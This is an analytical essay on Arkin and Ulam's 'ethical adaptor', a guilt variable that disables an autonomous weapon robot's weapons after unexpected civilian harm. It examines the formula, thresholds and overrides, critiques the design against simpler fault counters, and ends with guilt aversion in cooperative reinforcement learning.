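There were no friendly casualties, so the first product is zero. The two deaths contribute 2, the excessive casualties 50 and the excessive damage 25. The mission factor reduces the total of 77 by a quarter, so the guilt variable rises by 57.75. The variable can go up to 100 in this simulation, and this increase is enough to make the robot lose its largest bombs.

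The same strike, with the same victims and damage, would produce a different increase in guilt on a mission of different importance. The increase also depends on the harm the governor predicted. If it had predicted both deaths and the damage to the building, and had approved the strike because the target was important enough, the adaptor would add no guilt, because the actual harm would match the prediction.

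| Version of the strike | Calculation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Low military necessity | 1 × 77 | 77 |
| Medium military necessity (published example) | 0.75 × 77 | 57.75 |
| High military necessity | 0.5 × 77 | 38.5 |
| All the harm predicted, any necessity | No calculation, because nothing exceeded the prediction | 0 |

The last row fits the adaptor's purpose of responding to harm that the governor missed, but it makes guilt rise quite abruptly. Suppose the governor predicts two deaths on a medium mission, but the strike kills three people and damages no buildings. If the one unexpected death counts as one excessive casualty, guilt increases by 0.75 × (3 + 50) = 39.75. The two predicted deaths, which would have added nothing by themselves, now contribute only 1.5 of that total.

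### The terms missing from the sum

The published calculation leaves out two parts of the formula, the personal offset θ and the operator term τ. Arkin and colleagues do not say why. The simplest explanation is that both were zero in the simulation.

With an offset of 10 and no operator term, the increase would be 0.75 × (77 − 10) = 50.25. With an operator term of 10 and no offset, it would be 0.75 × (77 + 10) = 65.25, so the mission factor would also reduce the effect of an operator's criticism. If both were 10, they would cancel out and the increase would be 57.75 again.

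Smits and De Boeck faced a similar overlap in the psychological model, because adding the same number to every threshold and every situation leaves the probabilities unchanged. They resolved it by fixing the average of the component values at zero. The robot does not need this fix, since its offset and operator term come from different sources. But the overlap means that a commander could cancel the effect of any given level of criticism by setting a high enough offset before the mission.

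A high offset could also make the guilt variable fall after an unexpectedly harmful strike. If a strike does nothing worse than damage a building, which gives a β of 25, and the robot's offset is 30, the formula gives 0.75 × (25 − 30) = −3.75. Arkin and colleagues state that the variable can only go up during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. The software would therefore need an extra rule, which they do not mention, that treats negative results as zero. The adaptor would then ignore any harm with a β below the offset.

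The infinite weight also needs special handling. When there are no friendly casualties, the first term of the published calculation is zero times infinity, which is undefined in ordinary mathematics. In standard computer arithmetic for decimals, it produces an error value called "not a number", which spreads to the whole sum. A simple separate rule fixes this by setting the variable to its maximum after any friendly casualty and ignoring the term otherwise. The simulation presumably did something similar.

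### Where the wording is ambiguous

The number 1 that multiplies the weight of 50 is harder to explain. Arkin and colleagues define this component as the number of noncombatant casualties beyond those that the target's military necessity allows, but the strike killed two people and the robot had predicted none. They explain that the casualties and damage were at low levels, which they treat as "an underestimate of a single magnitude". This sounds like a grade on a scale of errors, perhaps with 1 for a small error and 2 for a larger one. They never describe such a scale, so it is unclear how many deaths would raise the grade to 2.

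Two other readings are possible. The component might be the number of deaths beyond the prediction, because Arkin and colleagues also write that it is related to the difference between the two estimates. Or it might be the number beyond the allowance, as in the definition. The prediction and the allowance can differ, since the governor may predict no deaths in an attack on a target important enough to justify two. The table shows what each reading would add for the same strike, if the entry for the damaged building stays at 1.

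| Meaning of "excessive casualties" | Entry | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of the error (apparently the published method) | 1 | 57.75 |
| Deaths beyond the prediction | 2 | 95.25 |
| Deaths beyond the allowance, if it was one | 1 | 57.75 |
| Deaths beyond the allowance, if it was two | 0 | 20.25 |

The highest of these is more than four times the lowest, and a value of 95.25 would put the robot close to the maximum after a single strike. Anyone building the adaptor from the published description would have to settle this before choosing weights.

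It is also unclear whether predicted deaths can raise the variable by themselves. Arkin and colleagues write that the robot evaluates friendly casualties and total noncombatant casualties "without regard to differences" between the estimates. Taken alone, this could mean that two correctly predicted deaths on a medium mission add 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The more natural reading is that the adaptor compares the estimates first and calculates an increase only if something exceeded the prediction, so those deaths add nothing.

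The difference between the two readings is small for noncombatants, because their weight is only 1, but very large for friendly casualties. According to the description accompanying the weights, any friendly casualty results in maximum guilt. But if the governor correctly predicted that a strike would kill one friendly soldier, there would be no unexpected harm and the adaptor would add no guilt.

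## How a rising guilt variable takes weapons away

After each increase, the ethical adaptor compares the guilt variable with the threshold for each group of weapons on board. If the variable has passed a group's threshold, the adaptor switches off those weapons, and the robot continues the mission with whatever it has left.

### Weapon classes and their thresholds

Before the mission, the designer sorts the weapons into classes of similar destructive power. Arkin and colleagues suggest that high explosives might form one class and a chain gun (a motor-driven automatic gun) another. Each class has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest, so the robot loses it first. The designer or the commander also sets a maximum for the guilt variable, and a robot that reaches it loses every weapon.

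Suppose a robot carries bombs, missiles and a gun, and the designer sets their thresholds at 40, 70 and 100. If a strike raises the variable from 0 to 45, the robot loses its bombs. If another strike raises it to 60, the robot loses nothing more, because 60 is below the threshold for missiles. A much worse first strike that raised the variable straight to 80 would have taken away both bombs and missiles.

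Careful strikes do not lower the guilt variable, so the robot cannot use them to regain a weapon. After ten careful strikes following the first bad one, the variable would still be at 45 and the bombs would still be switched off.

Losing a weapon also narrows the governor's choices, since the governor presumably excludes switched-off weapons from its search for the best way to attack. The governor can still approve an attack on the same target with a missile, which makes a smaller explosion, but Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the bombs might have been more effective.

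### Losing every weapon

The rule for the maximum is

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

V_guilt is the current value of the guilt variable and Max_guilt is its maximum. P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions the system accepts as ethical, and ∅ is the empty set. Normally the governor lets the robot fire if the proposed strike belongs to P_l-ethical. When that set is empty, no strike qualifies, so the robot cannot fire even at a lawful target in an open field.

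Arkin and colleagues specify that once the variable passes the maximum, the robot stays disarmed until people have carried out an after-action review, which examines its conduct once the mission is over. This holds even if the variable later falls, so the software has to record separately that the variable passed the maximum.

The rule is looser for a robot that has lost only some of its weapons. The adaptor switches off a single class of weapons "for the remainder of the mission", with no mention of a review. Read literally, this would let a robot that lost its bombs on one mission carry them again on the next, even if nobody had looked into what went wrong.

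The formula also differs slightly from the description of the prototype. In the formula, the variable has to exceed the maximum, but in the prototype it only has to reach it. This would matter if the software capped the variable at its maximum of 100, because the variable could then never exceed 100, and the robot would keep its weapons after the worst possible strike. A programmer can avoid this by testing whether the variable is at least 100.

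### Unarmed work and overrides

A disarmed robot can stay in the field for work such as reconnaissance or surveillance. In the opinion survey that Arkin summarised for the Army, respondents found reconnaissance the most acceptable role for military robots and crowd control the least.

An operator may be able to give the robot its weapons back, but Arkin and colleagues would require him to take responsibility explicitly and submit to an external review of the decision. They do not explain how this override would affect the guilt variable.

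The details of the override would greatly affect what the robot can do next. If the override resets the variable to zero, the robot could do as much unexpected harm as before without losing all its weapons. If it restores the weapons but leaves the variable at 100, the next unexpected death could disarm the robot again at once. A designer could also restore the weapons for a single strike, which would make the operator answer for each attack separately. In all these cases, the governor would presumably still check every strike, since overriding the adaptor does not change the laws of war.

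### One cut-off or several

In Arkin's original 2007 design, the robot kept all its weapons until the variable passed a single cut-off, then lost them all. Arkin and Ulam added the weapon classes in the 2009 prototype and kept the old rule as the last step, for when the variable reaches its maximum.

The table compares the prototype with two versions of the single cut-off, using the strike from the published calculation, which raised the variable from 0 to 57.75.

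| Rule | Weapons left after the strike |
|---|---|
| Single cut-off at 100 | Bombs, missiles and gun |
| Single cut-off at 50 | None |
| Weapon classes, maximum of 100 | Missiles and gun |

With a single cut-off at 100, the robot could drop the same kind of bomb on its next target right after unexpectedly killing two people. A cut-off at 50 prevents this but takes the robot out of the fighting after one mistake. The graded version improves on the original design by restricting the robot early without disarming it completely.

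The improvement makes the adaptor harder to set up. For this simulation, a designer has to choose more than a dozen numbers: four weights, three mission factors, three margins, a personal offset, a maximum and the weapon-class thresholds. Arkin and colleagues reply that many control systems have a comparable number of settings. This is true, but an engineer tuning an autopilot can check the settings against how well the aircraft holds its course, while nobody has an equally clear measure of how many points a civilian death should add.

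The settings also interact. A threshold of 100 allows more harm on an important mission than on a minor one, because of the mission factor. Suppose each strike unexpectedly kills one noncombatant, which is one more than the target's military necessity allows, and damages no buildings. With the weights from the simulation, the variable rises like this:

| Military necessity of the mission | Increase per strike | Strike that disarms the robot |
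|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | Second |
| Medium | 38.25 | Third |
| High | 25.5 | Fourth |

A commander who reads "maximum 100" on a screen would need to know the mission factor to work out how many such deaths the setting allows.

### The simulated mission

Arkin and colleagues tested the adaptor in a series of scenarios in MissionLab and describe one in detail. In a declared war, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones, the areas where it may attack. It has orders to attack any enemy fighters it identifies in those zones. It carries precision-guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, and each is a separate weapon class.

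In the first kill zone, the helicopter finds an enemy unit and drops a guided bomb. The published calculation for this strike gives a guilt value of 57.75. That is above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor switches them off and the helicopter flies on.

In the second kill zone it finds another target. Its bombs are unavailable, so it attacks with Hellfire missiles, and the harm again exceeds the prediction because more noncombatants die than predicted. The variable reaches its maximum, and the adaptor switches off the missiles and the gun. The simulation's display shows how the software calculated the increase and shows an operator starting to override the restriction.

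The overview paper does not give the weapon-class thresholds, but these events narrow them down. The threshold for bombs must have been below 57.75, because the robot lost its bombs after the first strike. The threshold for missiles must have been at least 57.75, because the robot could still fire them. The gun's threshold could have been anywhere from 57.75 to 100.

The overview also leaves out the calculation for the second strike. That strike had to add at least 42.25 to bring the variable to its maximum of 100. If it killed two people, as the first did, with the same size of error and no damage to buildings, it would have added only 0.75 × (2 + 50) = 39, bringing the variable to 96.75. The table uses the published weights to show which of several example strikes would have added enough.

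| Unexpected harm in the second strike | Increase | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two deaths | 39 | 96.75 |
| Six deaths | 42 | 99.75 |
| Seven deaths | 42.75 | 100.5 |
| Two deaths and a damaged building | 57.75 | 115.5 |
| Two deaths, with an error graded 2 instead of 1 | 76.5 | 134.25 |

Most likely, the second strike also damaged a building or the software graded the error as larger. Criticism from an operator could also explain the difference, since an operator term of 5 added to the two deaths would bring the total to 100.5. But the calculation for the first strike had no operator term, and the description of the second includes only casualties.

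Oddly, the placeholder weights make the grade of the error matter far more than the number of dead. In the table, four more deaths at the same grade add only 3 points, so a strike that kills six people leaves the robot just below the maximum.

### What the simulation can show

In his report to the Army, Arkin called the simulation a "proof of concept demonstration" and claimed that it showed the usefulness of guilt for "altering behavior based on emotional state". "Proof of concept" is a fair description, because all the steps worked together as the designers intended. The software detected that a strike had gone worse than predicted, updated the guilt variable, switched off the right weapons and left the robot to fight with its other weapons. After the second strike, it stopped the robot from firing at all.

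One run is not enough to tell whether the adaptor saves lives, and the overview paper reports no run of the same mission without it for comparison. The second strike killed noncombatants even though the robot had already lost its bombs. A bomb might have killed more of them, or the missile might have been the wrong choice for that target.

Running the mission a thousand times would not by itself help much in judging the adaptor, because Arkin and colleagues defined all the data in the scenario arbitrarily. If the designers choose how often the governor is wrong and by how much, they also largely decide how useful the adaptor will be. If they make the governor underestimate the blast of large bombs but predict the effects of missiles correctly, taking away the bombs will prevent many deaths. If the governor usually errs by confusing farmers with fighters, the adaptor will do much less good,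 since the robot can make that mistake with any weapon.

A useful test would start with realistic errors, perhaps from records of real air strikes. Experimenters could then run the same simulated missions with no adaptor, with a single cut-off and with weapon classes, counting the noncombatant deaths and the targets that escape. They would need both counts because a robot that never fires causes no collateral damage but is useless as a weapon. The test could also include a simple rule, such as stopping after any unexpected death, to find out whether the guilt formula does better than something much easier to build.

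Arkin and colleagues gave a more modest defence of the adaptor, arguing that a robot that can lay down its weapons after something unforeseen is better than one with no such mechanism. That seems right, but the same argument would support almost any rule that disarms a robot after a mistake.

### The part that was missing

The after-action review was meant to give the robot its weapons back and to include a reflection on what had caused the guilt variable to rise, which could lead to new prohibitions for later missions. For example, if the robot had lost its bombs because it underestimated their effect near old brick houses, the system could gain a rule against using them there. The governor would then enforce that rule before every strike.

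Arkin and colleagues had not yet implemented this part when they wrote the overview. It is the prototype's most important omission, because this part would let the robot learn. If the variable resets to zero for the next mission, which seems to be the intention, the robot will go out with the same weapons and the same faulty estimates.

The missing review would have been much harder to build than the rest of the system. Switching off a bomb requires only a comparison between two numbers, but writing a new prohibition requires an explanation of the mistake, which the guilt variable does not contain. The review would need the original sensor data, the governor's prediction and probably a person who could work out why they disagreed.

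### What became of the prototype

Georgia Tech's interview notice *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* (July 2009) described the ethical decisions that the adaptor would "theoretically" allow a robot to make. Arkin told Hyman, who interviewed him for Communications of the ACM, that the Defense Department was still talking to him, which might mean it was interested in more research.

Five years later, the system was still a laboratory prototype. In the slides for his talk *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Arkin (2014) listed the adaptor as part of the architecture and reported successful tests in simulated missions. He also wrote that the use of AI and robotics to reduce ethical violations in the military "does not yet appear anywhere", though he hoped this was changing. The following month, he spoke about ethical robots to scientists and engineers from the Army Research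 Laboratory, according to McNally (2014) in *Seeking the ethical robot*.

The slides also listed open research problems, including the old difficulty of telling fighters from civilians and the problem of judging military necessity in the field. The adaptor needs that second judgment to work out how much harm the target justified.

By this time, the public debate was mostly about whether to allow autonomous weapons at all. Arkin noted that Human Rights Watch had called for a ban in November 2012, that the US Department of Defense had imposed restrictions the same month, and that a call for a moratorium had reached the UN Human Rights Council in April 2013. He preferred a moratorium to a ban because he still thought the technology might save civilian lives. He also wanted to limit its first uses to specialised missions where the robots would meet few civilians, such as guarding a demilitarised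 zone. A robot on such a mission would have fewer chances to do the kind of harm that raises the guilt variable.

Arkin took the idea of moral emotions into civilian robotics. In 2014 his projects included an ethical architecture for health-care robots that would work with people with Parkinson's disease. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described a three-year project on how robots could reconcile ethical theories that recommend different actions. The US National Science Foundation funded both projects.

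He later returned to weapons with a different approach. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, cites work from 2024 and proposes a way to score a weapon before anyone deploys it. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funded the work, and two of the four authors are at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The score includes a number for compliance with the laws of war, where 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept. Letters can be added to show that the weapon does more than the law requires. For instance, A stands for the principle of double intention, so a weapon with a score of 1A would be barely lawful but would also try to reduce civilian harm.

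Arkin and colleagues plan to work out the score by simulating many variations of a mission and assessing how the weapon behaves in each. They combine these assessments with ratings of how ethically difficult the mission is and how capable the weapon is. Their example is an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, a scenario the group had already used to test the governor.

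The method is meant to help commanders decide whether to send the weapon out at all. It has no guilt variable and does not switch off weapons during a mission, but its many simulated variations would be well suited to testing the adaptor. Engineers could run each variation with and without the adaptor to find out whether it reduces civilian deaths, which they could not learn from the 2009 demonstration.

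## Hard cases for the restriction rule

The rule that ties weapons to the guilt variable will sometimes let a robot keep weapons it should lose and take away weapons it should keep. Arkin and Ulam chose the weights in their simulation arbitrarily, and a designer can change them, so a bad result caused by a particular weight is not a serious objection. Problems that changing the numbers cannot fix matter more.

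### Deaths the robot predicted

Suppose the governor approves a strike on a very important target and correctly predicts that it will kill ten noncombatants. The harm matches the prediction, so the guilt variable stays at zero. Five such strikes would kill fifty people and leave the robot with every weapon. If another robot on a medium mission unexpectedly kills one person, and the target did not justify the death, its variable rises by 38.25. Even if the adaptor counted predicted deaths, as one reading of the published description allows, the ten deaths from one strike would add only 7.5.

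There is a good legal reason not to restrict weapons after harm that was expected and proportionate. Under the customary rule of proportionality, compiled by the International Committee of the Red Cross and quoted by the philosopher Zając (2023), commanders must weigh the civilian harm that "may be expected" from an attack. Their decision is judged on the information they have before the attack, which is also when the governor evaluates it. If ten deaths were expected and proportionate, and ten people died, nothing malfunctioned, so switching off the bombs would not fix anything.

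This is a fair defence of the adaptor as a detector of bad predictions, but it leaves lawful deaths entirely to the governor, and there can be many of them. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale quote Neta Crawford's conclusion that many collateral deaths are "foreseeable, foreseen, and preventable, albeit strictly legal". Crawford points out that civilian killings rose and fell as the US military changed its rules of engagement. A robot with permissive rules and accurate predictions could kill many people without its guilt variable ever rising.

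Because the rule compares actual harm with predicted harm, overestimating harm can also keep guilt from rising. If the software predicts twelve deaths whenever ten are likely, two extra deaths would not raise guilt. The governor would reject the strike as disproportionate if the target were minor, but the overestimate would not block a strike on a target important enough to justify twelve deaths.

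Changing the weights would not solve either problem. A designer could add a separate count of all noncombatant deaths, predicted or not, and have the robot report to a commander when the count reached a set number.

### Friendly casualties

A single unexpected friendly casualty raises the variable to its maximum and disarms the robot. Armies usually count the wounded as casualties, so one soldier's shrapnel wound could be enough. On a mission of low necessity, an unexpected noncombatant death that the target's importance would have justified adds only 1, so it would take a hundred such deaths to disarm the robot. Deaths that the target does not justify add much more, and two strikes that each caused one such death would disarm the robot on a low-necessity mission.

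Arkin and colleagues do not explain the infinite weight. One possible defence is that a robot should know where its own side's troops are, so hitting one means something has gone badly wrong. But a robot that kills a farmer it mistook for a fighter has also failed badly at identification, and on a medium mission this adds only 38.25 to its guilt.

The weights look worse as a statement of what lives are worth. Zając cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argued that a nation may prefer its own civilians to enemy civilians but must trade its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives "at roughly one to one". Hurka was discussing what an army may do to save its soldiers, not when to disarm a weapon, but the infinite ratio in the weights is still far from the one he proposed.

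Friendly fire also has the heaviest weight, though few people in the project's own survey seem to have worried about it. Arkin reported that the main concern about using robots in war was the risk to civilian lives. The roboticists did not see friendly fire as much of a benefit or a concern, which suggested that they expected robots to make little difference to it.

A designer could solve this problem by changing only the numbers, for example by giving infinite weight to any noncombatant death that results from mistaken identity. The robot would then lose its weapons more often, and commanders might object.

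### Important missions

The strike in the published calculation killed two people and damaged a building. On a mission of low or medium necessity, two such strikes take the variable past 100, and the robot loses all its weapons after four deaths. On a mission of high necessity, each strike adds only 38.5, so the variable is at 77 after two and the robot can make a third, bringing the deaths to six before it loses all its weapons.

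The robot may also keep its bombs for longer. If the bombs' threshold is 50, one such strike disables them on a medium-necessity mission, but on a high-necessity mission the robot can use them again.

Arkin and colleagues intended the factor to work this way, presumably because disarming a robot is a greater loss when its mission matters more. But a mission's importance is not evidence that the robot's predictions are accurate, and the formula already allows more harm for important targets before the heavier weights apply.

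The mission factor also gives commanders a reason to rate their missions highly. Zając notes that some legal writers would judge military advantage by the attacking commander's own state of mind. He prefers the standard of a reasonable commander, because an actual commander may overvalue holding a useless position. Arkin and colleagues describe no similar check on whoever sets the factor.

The mission factor also fits poorly with the group's view of the laws of war. When they designed the responsibility advisor, Arkin and colleagues considered four attitudes to these laws that Walzer had described. One is a slow erosion, in which "the moral urgency of the cause" makes the enemy's rights count for less. The group wanted robots to obey the laws strictly, whatever the consequences, and left any exception to humans facing an imminent catastrophe. The mission factor does not let an unlawful strike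 past the governor, but it makes civilian deaths count for less when the cause is urgent. A designer could remove the factor and let people decide, through an override, whether a mission is important enough to give the robot its weapons back.

### Smaller weapons and bystanders

The *New York Times* item repeated in *Moral Machines* says that as guilt grows, the robots may choose weapons "with less risk of collateral damage". But the adaptor ranks weapons by destructive power, and a less powerful weapon sometimes puts more people at risk. Suppose one guided bomb would destroy an enemy truck, with a 20% chance of killing a bystander, while a gun would need three passes, each with a 10% chance. On average, the bomb would kill 0.2 bystanders and the gun 0.3.

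The governor can still pick the best remaining weapon or refuse to attack. But by its own estimates, the best option on a shorter list can never be better than the best on the full list, so taking weapons away can improve the choice only if the estimates are wrong.

This is a reasonable suspicion after a strike has done more harm than predicted. When nobody knows how wrong the estimates are, it makes sense to prefer the weapon with the less harmful worst case. A bomb that misses can bring down an apartment building, which a burst of gunfire usually can't do. The ranking makes more sense as a limit on the worst outcome than as a way to reduce average harm.

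The adaptor switches off weapons in the same order regardless of which one did the damage. Suppose the helicopter in the simulation had first attacked with a Hellfire missile and done the same harm as it did with the bomb. The guilt variable would have risen to 57.75, and the adaptor would have switched off the bombs, which the helicopter had not used, but left it the missiles. No choice of weights can fix this while all the weapons share one total. A separate total for each weapon class would let the adaptor switch off the missiles first.

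### After the first deaths

LaGrandeur (2015), in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, objects that such software would act only after the robot had committed an atrocity. He also doubts that a literal-minded robot could learn much from one atrocity, since few battlefield situations are identical, and asks how many it would have to commit before it had enough examples to avoid committing more.

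A system that responds to its own errors can act only after an error, and the governor is there to prevent what errors it can beforehand. LaGrandeur's doubt about learning applies mainly to the after-action review, which was not part of the prototype. Switching off the bombs can reduce the harm from the next strike even if that strike is nothing like the last one. LaGrandeur also criticises reducing guilt to a true-or-false value, but the 2009 prototype stores a running total.

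A more serious problem is that the adaptor depends on an accurate count of civilian deaths. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. A Pentagon investigation called it an "honest mistake", according to Talbert and Wolfendale. Suppose a robot with an ethical adaptor had made this strike on a medium mission, expecting no civilian deaths. If it had counted the dead as militants, its guilt variable would have stayed at zero.

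Once someone corrected the count, the increase in guilt would have depended on how the software measured the error. If it graded the error as small, as in the published calculation, the deaths would have added 0.75 × (10 + 50) = 45, and the robot might have lost only its bombs. If it applied the weight of 50 to each unexpected death, the deaths would have added 382.5, nearly four times the maximum.

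In the published example, ground forces, not the robot, found the two dead noncombatants. A drone may strike where no friendly troops are nearby to look for casualties. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that the US military's organisation distorts what its members know, so even a report from the robot's own side may be poor evidence.

Some deaths happen too late to be counted in a quick assessment. Zając describes a strike on a bridge that also damages a power plant. In the days without electricity, people die of treatable illnesses because their phones are dead and they cannot call an ambulance. He thinks these deaths should count, and he suggests storing the locations of essential infrastructure in the weapon's memory, with restrictions on attacking near them. In Arkin's system, the governor would enforce these restrictions.

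To handle missing reports, a designer could make the robot lose a weapon by default after each strike with it, until someone else confirmed the result. This would make the robot much slower, perhaps too slow for a battle.

### Soldiers who depend on the robot

Zając retells a case described by Gary Solis, an expert on the laws of war. An American captain was under fire and had two wounded men to get to safety. After trying other ways to drive out the people in a nearby building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside, and killed them both. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, the strike would be permissible under Hurka's one-to-one standard. Zając adds that if there had been two mothers with two children each, the captain would not have been allowed to fire, even if holding fire meant losing his men.

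Suppose an armed robot is supporting the captain's unit, and the fighters shooting at his men are in an open field with no civilians nearby. The governor would approve an attack. But if earlier strikes in a crowded town have raised the guilt variable to its maximum, the robot cannot fire and the wounded men may die. Its mistakes in the town are weak evidence of how accurately it would predict the harm in an open field.

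Arkin often points out that a robot does not need to protect itself, so its own safety is less of a reason to keep it armed. But Arkin and colleagues also want it to be able to defend soldiers under attack, which it cannot do without weapons. Not firing is usually the safer error, but in this case it could lead to two people's deaths.

A disarmed robot can still act as a lookout, and a commander who learns of the problem in time can send another armed robot. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) requires the governor to notify the robot's planner whenever it intervenes, so that the planner can find another way to carry out the mission. On a high-necessity mission, one more bad strike would leave a robot at 77 unable to protect anyone, so the adaptor could warn the planner and the operator when the variable gets close to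 its maximum.

One of Zając's proposals for obeying proportionality is to use autonomous weapons only in places without civilians. The adaptor could use this as an intermediate step, so that a robot with a bad record could no longer fire near civilians but could still defend soldiers in an empty field. This would depend on the robot's ability to tell whether civilians were present, and the earlier harm may have happened because it failed to do so.

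### Overrides

An operator could save the wounded men by lifting the restriction, but the person who decides whether to ignore the robot's record may also be the one who most wants it to fire. In the simulated mission, the operator starts an override after two strikes that each killed noncombatants.

The two people needed to override the governor must send independent messages, and neither message may come from the robot. Arkin told Hyman that the report to military lawyers would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks. For the adaptor, the overview paper requires only that the operator accept responsibility and that there be an external review. If the two people are the operator and his immediate superior, both are probably under the same pressure to finish the mission, so an officer from outside the mission would be a better second person.

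One of the group's own test scenarios, taken from a video, shows what can go wrong when people decide. An Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents with a roadside bomb, killing two and wounding one, and a person then instructs the pilot to kill the wounded man. The group listed several possible violations of the laws of war in this event.

Even if an operator lifted the adaptor's restriction, the governor would block that instruction, because it classes a wounded enemy as a noncombatant. The operator would have to override the governor as well, which the group thought the system perhaps should not allow. The adaptor's override is easier to defend, since it can restore the robot's ability to make strikes that the governor classes as lawful.

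### Two simpler rules

A fault counter would add 1 whenever a strike did more harm than predicted and switch off weapons at set totals. A stricter grounding rule would make the robot stop firing after one unexplained noncombatant death and wait for a person to investigate. The table shows how each rule would respond to a single strike on a medium mission, using the published weights for the guilt variable.

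| Result of the strike | Guilt variable | Fault counter | Grounding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten deaths, all predicted | 0 | 0 | No effect |
| Unexpected, excessive damage to a building | +18.75 | +1 | No effect |
| One unexpected death that the target justified | +0.75 | +1 | Stops until explained |
| One unexpected death that the target did not justify | +38.25 | +1 | Stops until explained |
| Ten such deaths, graded as a small error | +45 | +1 | Stops until explained |

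The guilt variable's main advantage over the counter should be that it reflects how serious the harm was. It does this for buildings, but with the published weights and method, ten unjustified deaths add only 6.75 more to the variable than one death does. Applying the weight of 50 to each death would correct this, and so would a counter that added one point per death.

In the simulated mission, a simple counter that switched off the bombs after one fault and all the weapons after two would have taken away the same weapons at the same times. The designers would have had to choose only the three margins and two limits, instead of more than a dozen numbers.

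The grounding rule acts soonest, but it would also stop many robots that have nothing wrong with them. The next table returns to the robot with sound estimates that, by bad luck, kills an unpredicted noncombatant in one strike out of twenty. It shows how likely each rule would be to disarm this robot completely within twenty strikes if nobody intervened, and how many fatal errors a faulty robot could make before each rule disarmed it. The figures for the guilt variable assume that the mission is medium and that each error causes one death that the target did not justify.

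| Rule | Chance of disarming the sound robot | Fatal errors before a faulty robot loses all its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding after one death | 64% | 1 |
| Fault counter with a limit of two | 26% | 2 |
| Guilt variable with a maximum of 100 | 8% | 3 |

The guilt variable disarms the fewest sound robots because it allows the most mistakes, and a counter with a limit of three would do the same. Whether disarming fewer sound robots is worth more deaths depends on how quickly a person could investigate and let a sound robot continue. The grounding rule would be hard to improve on if this took ten minutes, but commanders would probably look for ways around it if it took a week.

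None of these rules considers how many strikes the robot has made. Three fatal errors in two hundred strikes count the same as three in a row. Engineers could instead compare the rate of unexpected deaths with the rate implied by the robot's own probabilities. This would better distinguish bad luck from bad judgement, but it would need many strikes to give a clear answer, and people would be dying in the meantime.

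Some critics would prefer simple safety devices. Moreno Muñoz (2017), in *The viability of 'embedded Ethics' in robotic military systems*, reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that engineers should make machines provably safe instead of trying to make them ethical. Driverless trains, for example, are "ethically oblivious, but safe". The comparison suits the grounding rule, which needs no ethical weights. But stopping usually makes a train safe, while a robot that stops firing may leave soldiers to die. Moreno Muñoz prefers a middle way, closer to the governor than to the adaptor, in which developers analyse foreseeable situations beforehand and build the agreed answers into the software.

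Unlike the grounding rule, the graded model can take away a robot's bombs and let it go on working with a smaller weapon. The model can also respond more strongly to worse harm than the plain counter can, although the published weights make poor use of this. A counter that added more points for more serious harm and had several limits would have both advantages without modeling an emotion.

### How far Arkin's defence goes

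Arkin and colleagues argue that the adaptor is better than nothing. They also say they designed the system to become steadily less destructive when outcomes are uncertain or the robot's information is inaccurate.

This is right about the weapons available, unless an operator intervenes. The restriction also makes the adaptor safer when it fails than most parts of an autonomous weapon. Badly chosen weights may make it react too late or disarm the robot too early, but they cannot make the robot attack anything the governor has rejected.

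The restriction rule does not guarantee fewer deaths, because a robot that loses a weapon may have to replace one bomb with three passes of a gun, or may be unable to help soldiers under fire. The case for the rule is strongest for a robot that hunts targets alone, where disarming it mostly means that some targets escape, and much weaker for a robot that protects a patrol.

The adaptor would improve on what often happens after people make such mistakes. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that calling civilian deaths honest mistakes makes them seem like misfortunes for which nobody is to blame. The adaptor would restrict the robot without waiting for anyone to admit fault, as long as the count of the dead was right, but so would a fault counter.

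"Better than nothing" also assumes that commanders would use the robot the same way with or without the adaptor. If they trusted the adaptor to restrain the robot and so sent the robot closer to civilians, more people might die than if the robot had no adaptor and its commanders were more careful.

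## Other ways of building guilt into artificial agents

Arkin and Ulam's robot loses access to weapons as its guilt variable rises. Other researchers have mostly studied how to get several artificial agents to cooperate when each could gain by not cooperating. In most of their designs, guilt lowers an agent's score but does not stop it from doing harm.

### Guilt aversion in reinforcement learning

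In game theory, guilt aversion is a preference for not letting another person end up with less than they expected. The economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg wrote it as a formula in 2007. In 2020, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues built it into agents that learn by trying actions and repeating the ones that earn more reward (*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*).

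They tested these agents on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters choose at the same moment between a stag and a hare. Catching the stag takes both hunters. The table shows the payoffs in one of their experiments, with the agent's own payoff first.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| Agent hunts hare | 30, 0 | 20, 20 |

If both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone. Hunting the stag together brings twice the reward, but a hunter who goes for the hare is sure of at least 20, while one who goes for the stag may get nothing. Agents that care only about their own reward often settle for hares.

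A guilt-averse agent subtracts a penalty from its own payoff:

penalty = sensitivity × max(0, payoff the other player expected − payoff the other player got)

The penalty is zero if the other player gets at least what it expected. The designer sets the sensitivity, which was 200 in this experiment. To estimate what the other player expected, the agent tracks how likely the other player is to hunt the stag and how likely the other player thinks the agent is to hunt it. It updates both beliefs after each game. Forming beliefs about someone else's beliefs is part of what psychologists call theory of mind.

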